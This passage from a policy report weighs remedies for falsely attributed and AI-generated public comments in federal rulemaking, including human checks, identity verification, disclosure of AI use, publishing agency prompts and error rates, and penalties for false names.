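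### Checking for a human, or for a name

H.R. 9643 would require agencies to check, when a comment arrives, whether a human being submitted it. The check would not cover whether a person wrote the comment or whether the name on it is real, so a contractor's employee typing in stolen names would pass. A disabled commenter who uses software to fill in the form might fail. GSA would have to update Regulations.gov within 18 months, and agencies with their own systems would have to do the same.

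Checking identity would do more to prevent false names, but it would have greater drawbacks. The IBM Center notes that people also have the right to comment anonymously, and a nurse who fears her employer may need to do so. But Mendelson points out that identity can be part of the evidence. For example, a comment about accessible bathrooms carries more weight when it comes from a wheelchair user. As a compromise, verification could be optional, so that the nurse could prove her job to the agency without being named in the public docket. The agency would then have to protect her details, and it would still have to read unverified comments.

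Correcting false names afterwards is less burdensome. ACUS recommended letting people report comments falsely filed in their names, even after the deadline, and ask the agency to anonymise or remove them. If the agency relies on such a comment, it should keep an anonymised copy in the docket and disclose that the name was false. This preserves the evidence, but corrections depend on victims finding the comments.

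State and local changes since the incidents of 2025 and 2026 have been modest. New Mexico has altered its comment website, and the South Coast air district is considering a human check, but neither measure would show that the person named on a comment had agreed to it.

### Disclosing the use of AI

None of the three texts requires commenters to disclose AI use. ACUS would have agencies flag the comments they identify as AI-generated and name any they relied on in a final rule. To flag a comment, an agency needs either a detector, which can raise the false alarms described earlier, or an admission from the sender.

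A question about AI use would be easy to add to the form, but fraudulent campaigns would lie, so the label would fall mainly on honest people. Officials might then trust the nurse less than a vendor's invented surgeon. H.R. 9643 partly avoids this problem, because it defines a computer-generated comment by whether software produced most of its "substance". The nurse could argue that her facts are her own even if a chatbot chose the words. Skerry likewise does not want to stop individuals using AI to write or edit their comments. Officials would learn more by asking who organised or supplied the letter.

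The case for disclosure by agencies is stronger, because they hold the public's letters and must give reasons for their decisions. Skerry proposes that agencies disclose when and how they use AI in a rulemaking, and which system. An essay at Notice & Comment sets out the legal and policy questions that make such disclosure useful. One possible legal basis is *Portland Cement v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), an appeals court decision that lawyers cite for the duty to reveal the technical studies behind a rule. Crews's warning applies here, since the Supreme Court might respond by discarding *Portland Cement*. Congress could avoid that risk by writing the disclosure duty into H.R. 9643, which currently regulates commenters' software but not agencies'.

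Requests under the Freedom of Information Act have been a slow substitute, although the law normally requires a response within 20 working days. Student Defense first asked the Education Department for its records in July 2025 and sued that October. In June 2026 the group sued again over later requests, including two from February about rulemaking (Student Defense, 2026). Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, has a similar case about AI and deregulation against four agencies. By the time such records arrive, the period for challenging a rule may have passed.

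### Publishing models, prompts and error rates

To find out whether the software was likely to miss the nurse, the hospital's lawyers would need the model's name, the prompts, the list of themes and the results of any tests, not just a statement that the agency "used AI." Ascher and Lewis would expect an agency to explain most of this in court. Skerry also wants the software tested before use and public reports comparing its work with people's. Corcoran would borrow the practices that officials and scholars developed for cost-benefit analysis, where agencies show their assumptions so that others can challenge them.

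Imbue's published code and the British evaluations of consultation software show that this is feasible. Human checking is the main expense. The most useful figure to publish would be recall on rare comments, measured with planted comments as described earlier.

Publishing the prompts creates a security risk, because a campaign that knows them can tailor its comments to them. Agencies could reduce this risk by releasing the prompts after the comment period closes, though they might then have to change them before the next docket.

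Contracts are another obstacle. According to an essay on procurement at Notice & Comment, the usual federal route for buying commercial products does not let agencies compel companies to reveal training data, model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) or audit logs. The essay concludes that agencies generally cannot use models bought this way in rulemaking and still comply with the APA. That conclusion seems too strong for comment sorting, because an agency can keep its own prompts and outputs and measure its own errors without seeing training data. It should still insist on access to logs.

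H.R. 67, a bill mainly about reviewing old regulations, would add AI to the tools agencies can use to assess mass comments, without adding safeguards. Public Citizen opposes the bill because it expects the reviews to weaken rules.

### Penalties for false names

False attribution can already be illegal, and New York used its own laws to obtain penalties from the lead generators in the net neutrality case. The state's 2021 report urged lawmakers to strengthen the law against unauthorised comments. H.R. 9643 would not create a new penalty.

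Unlike any check on the website, penalties apply however a comment arrives and whoever wrote the text. They also would not affect the nurse, who signed her own name. But they work only if someone can trace the sender. New York's investigation took about four years, and the sponsors still escaped penalties for lack of proof that they knew of the fraud.

That defence would be much less useful if sponsors had to keep proof of each person's consent and produce it when an agency asked. An association that emails its members would already have the proof, but a small volunteer group might not, so the requirement would need a threshold, perhaps a few thousand letters. Large campaigns could split up to stay below it, but each new front group would cost them money and leave more evidence for investigators.
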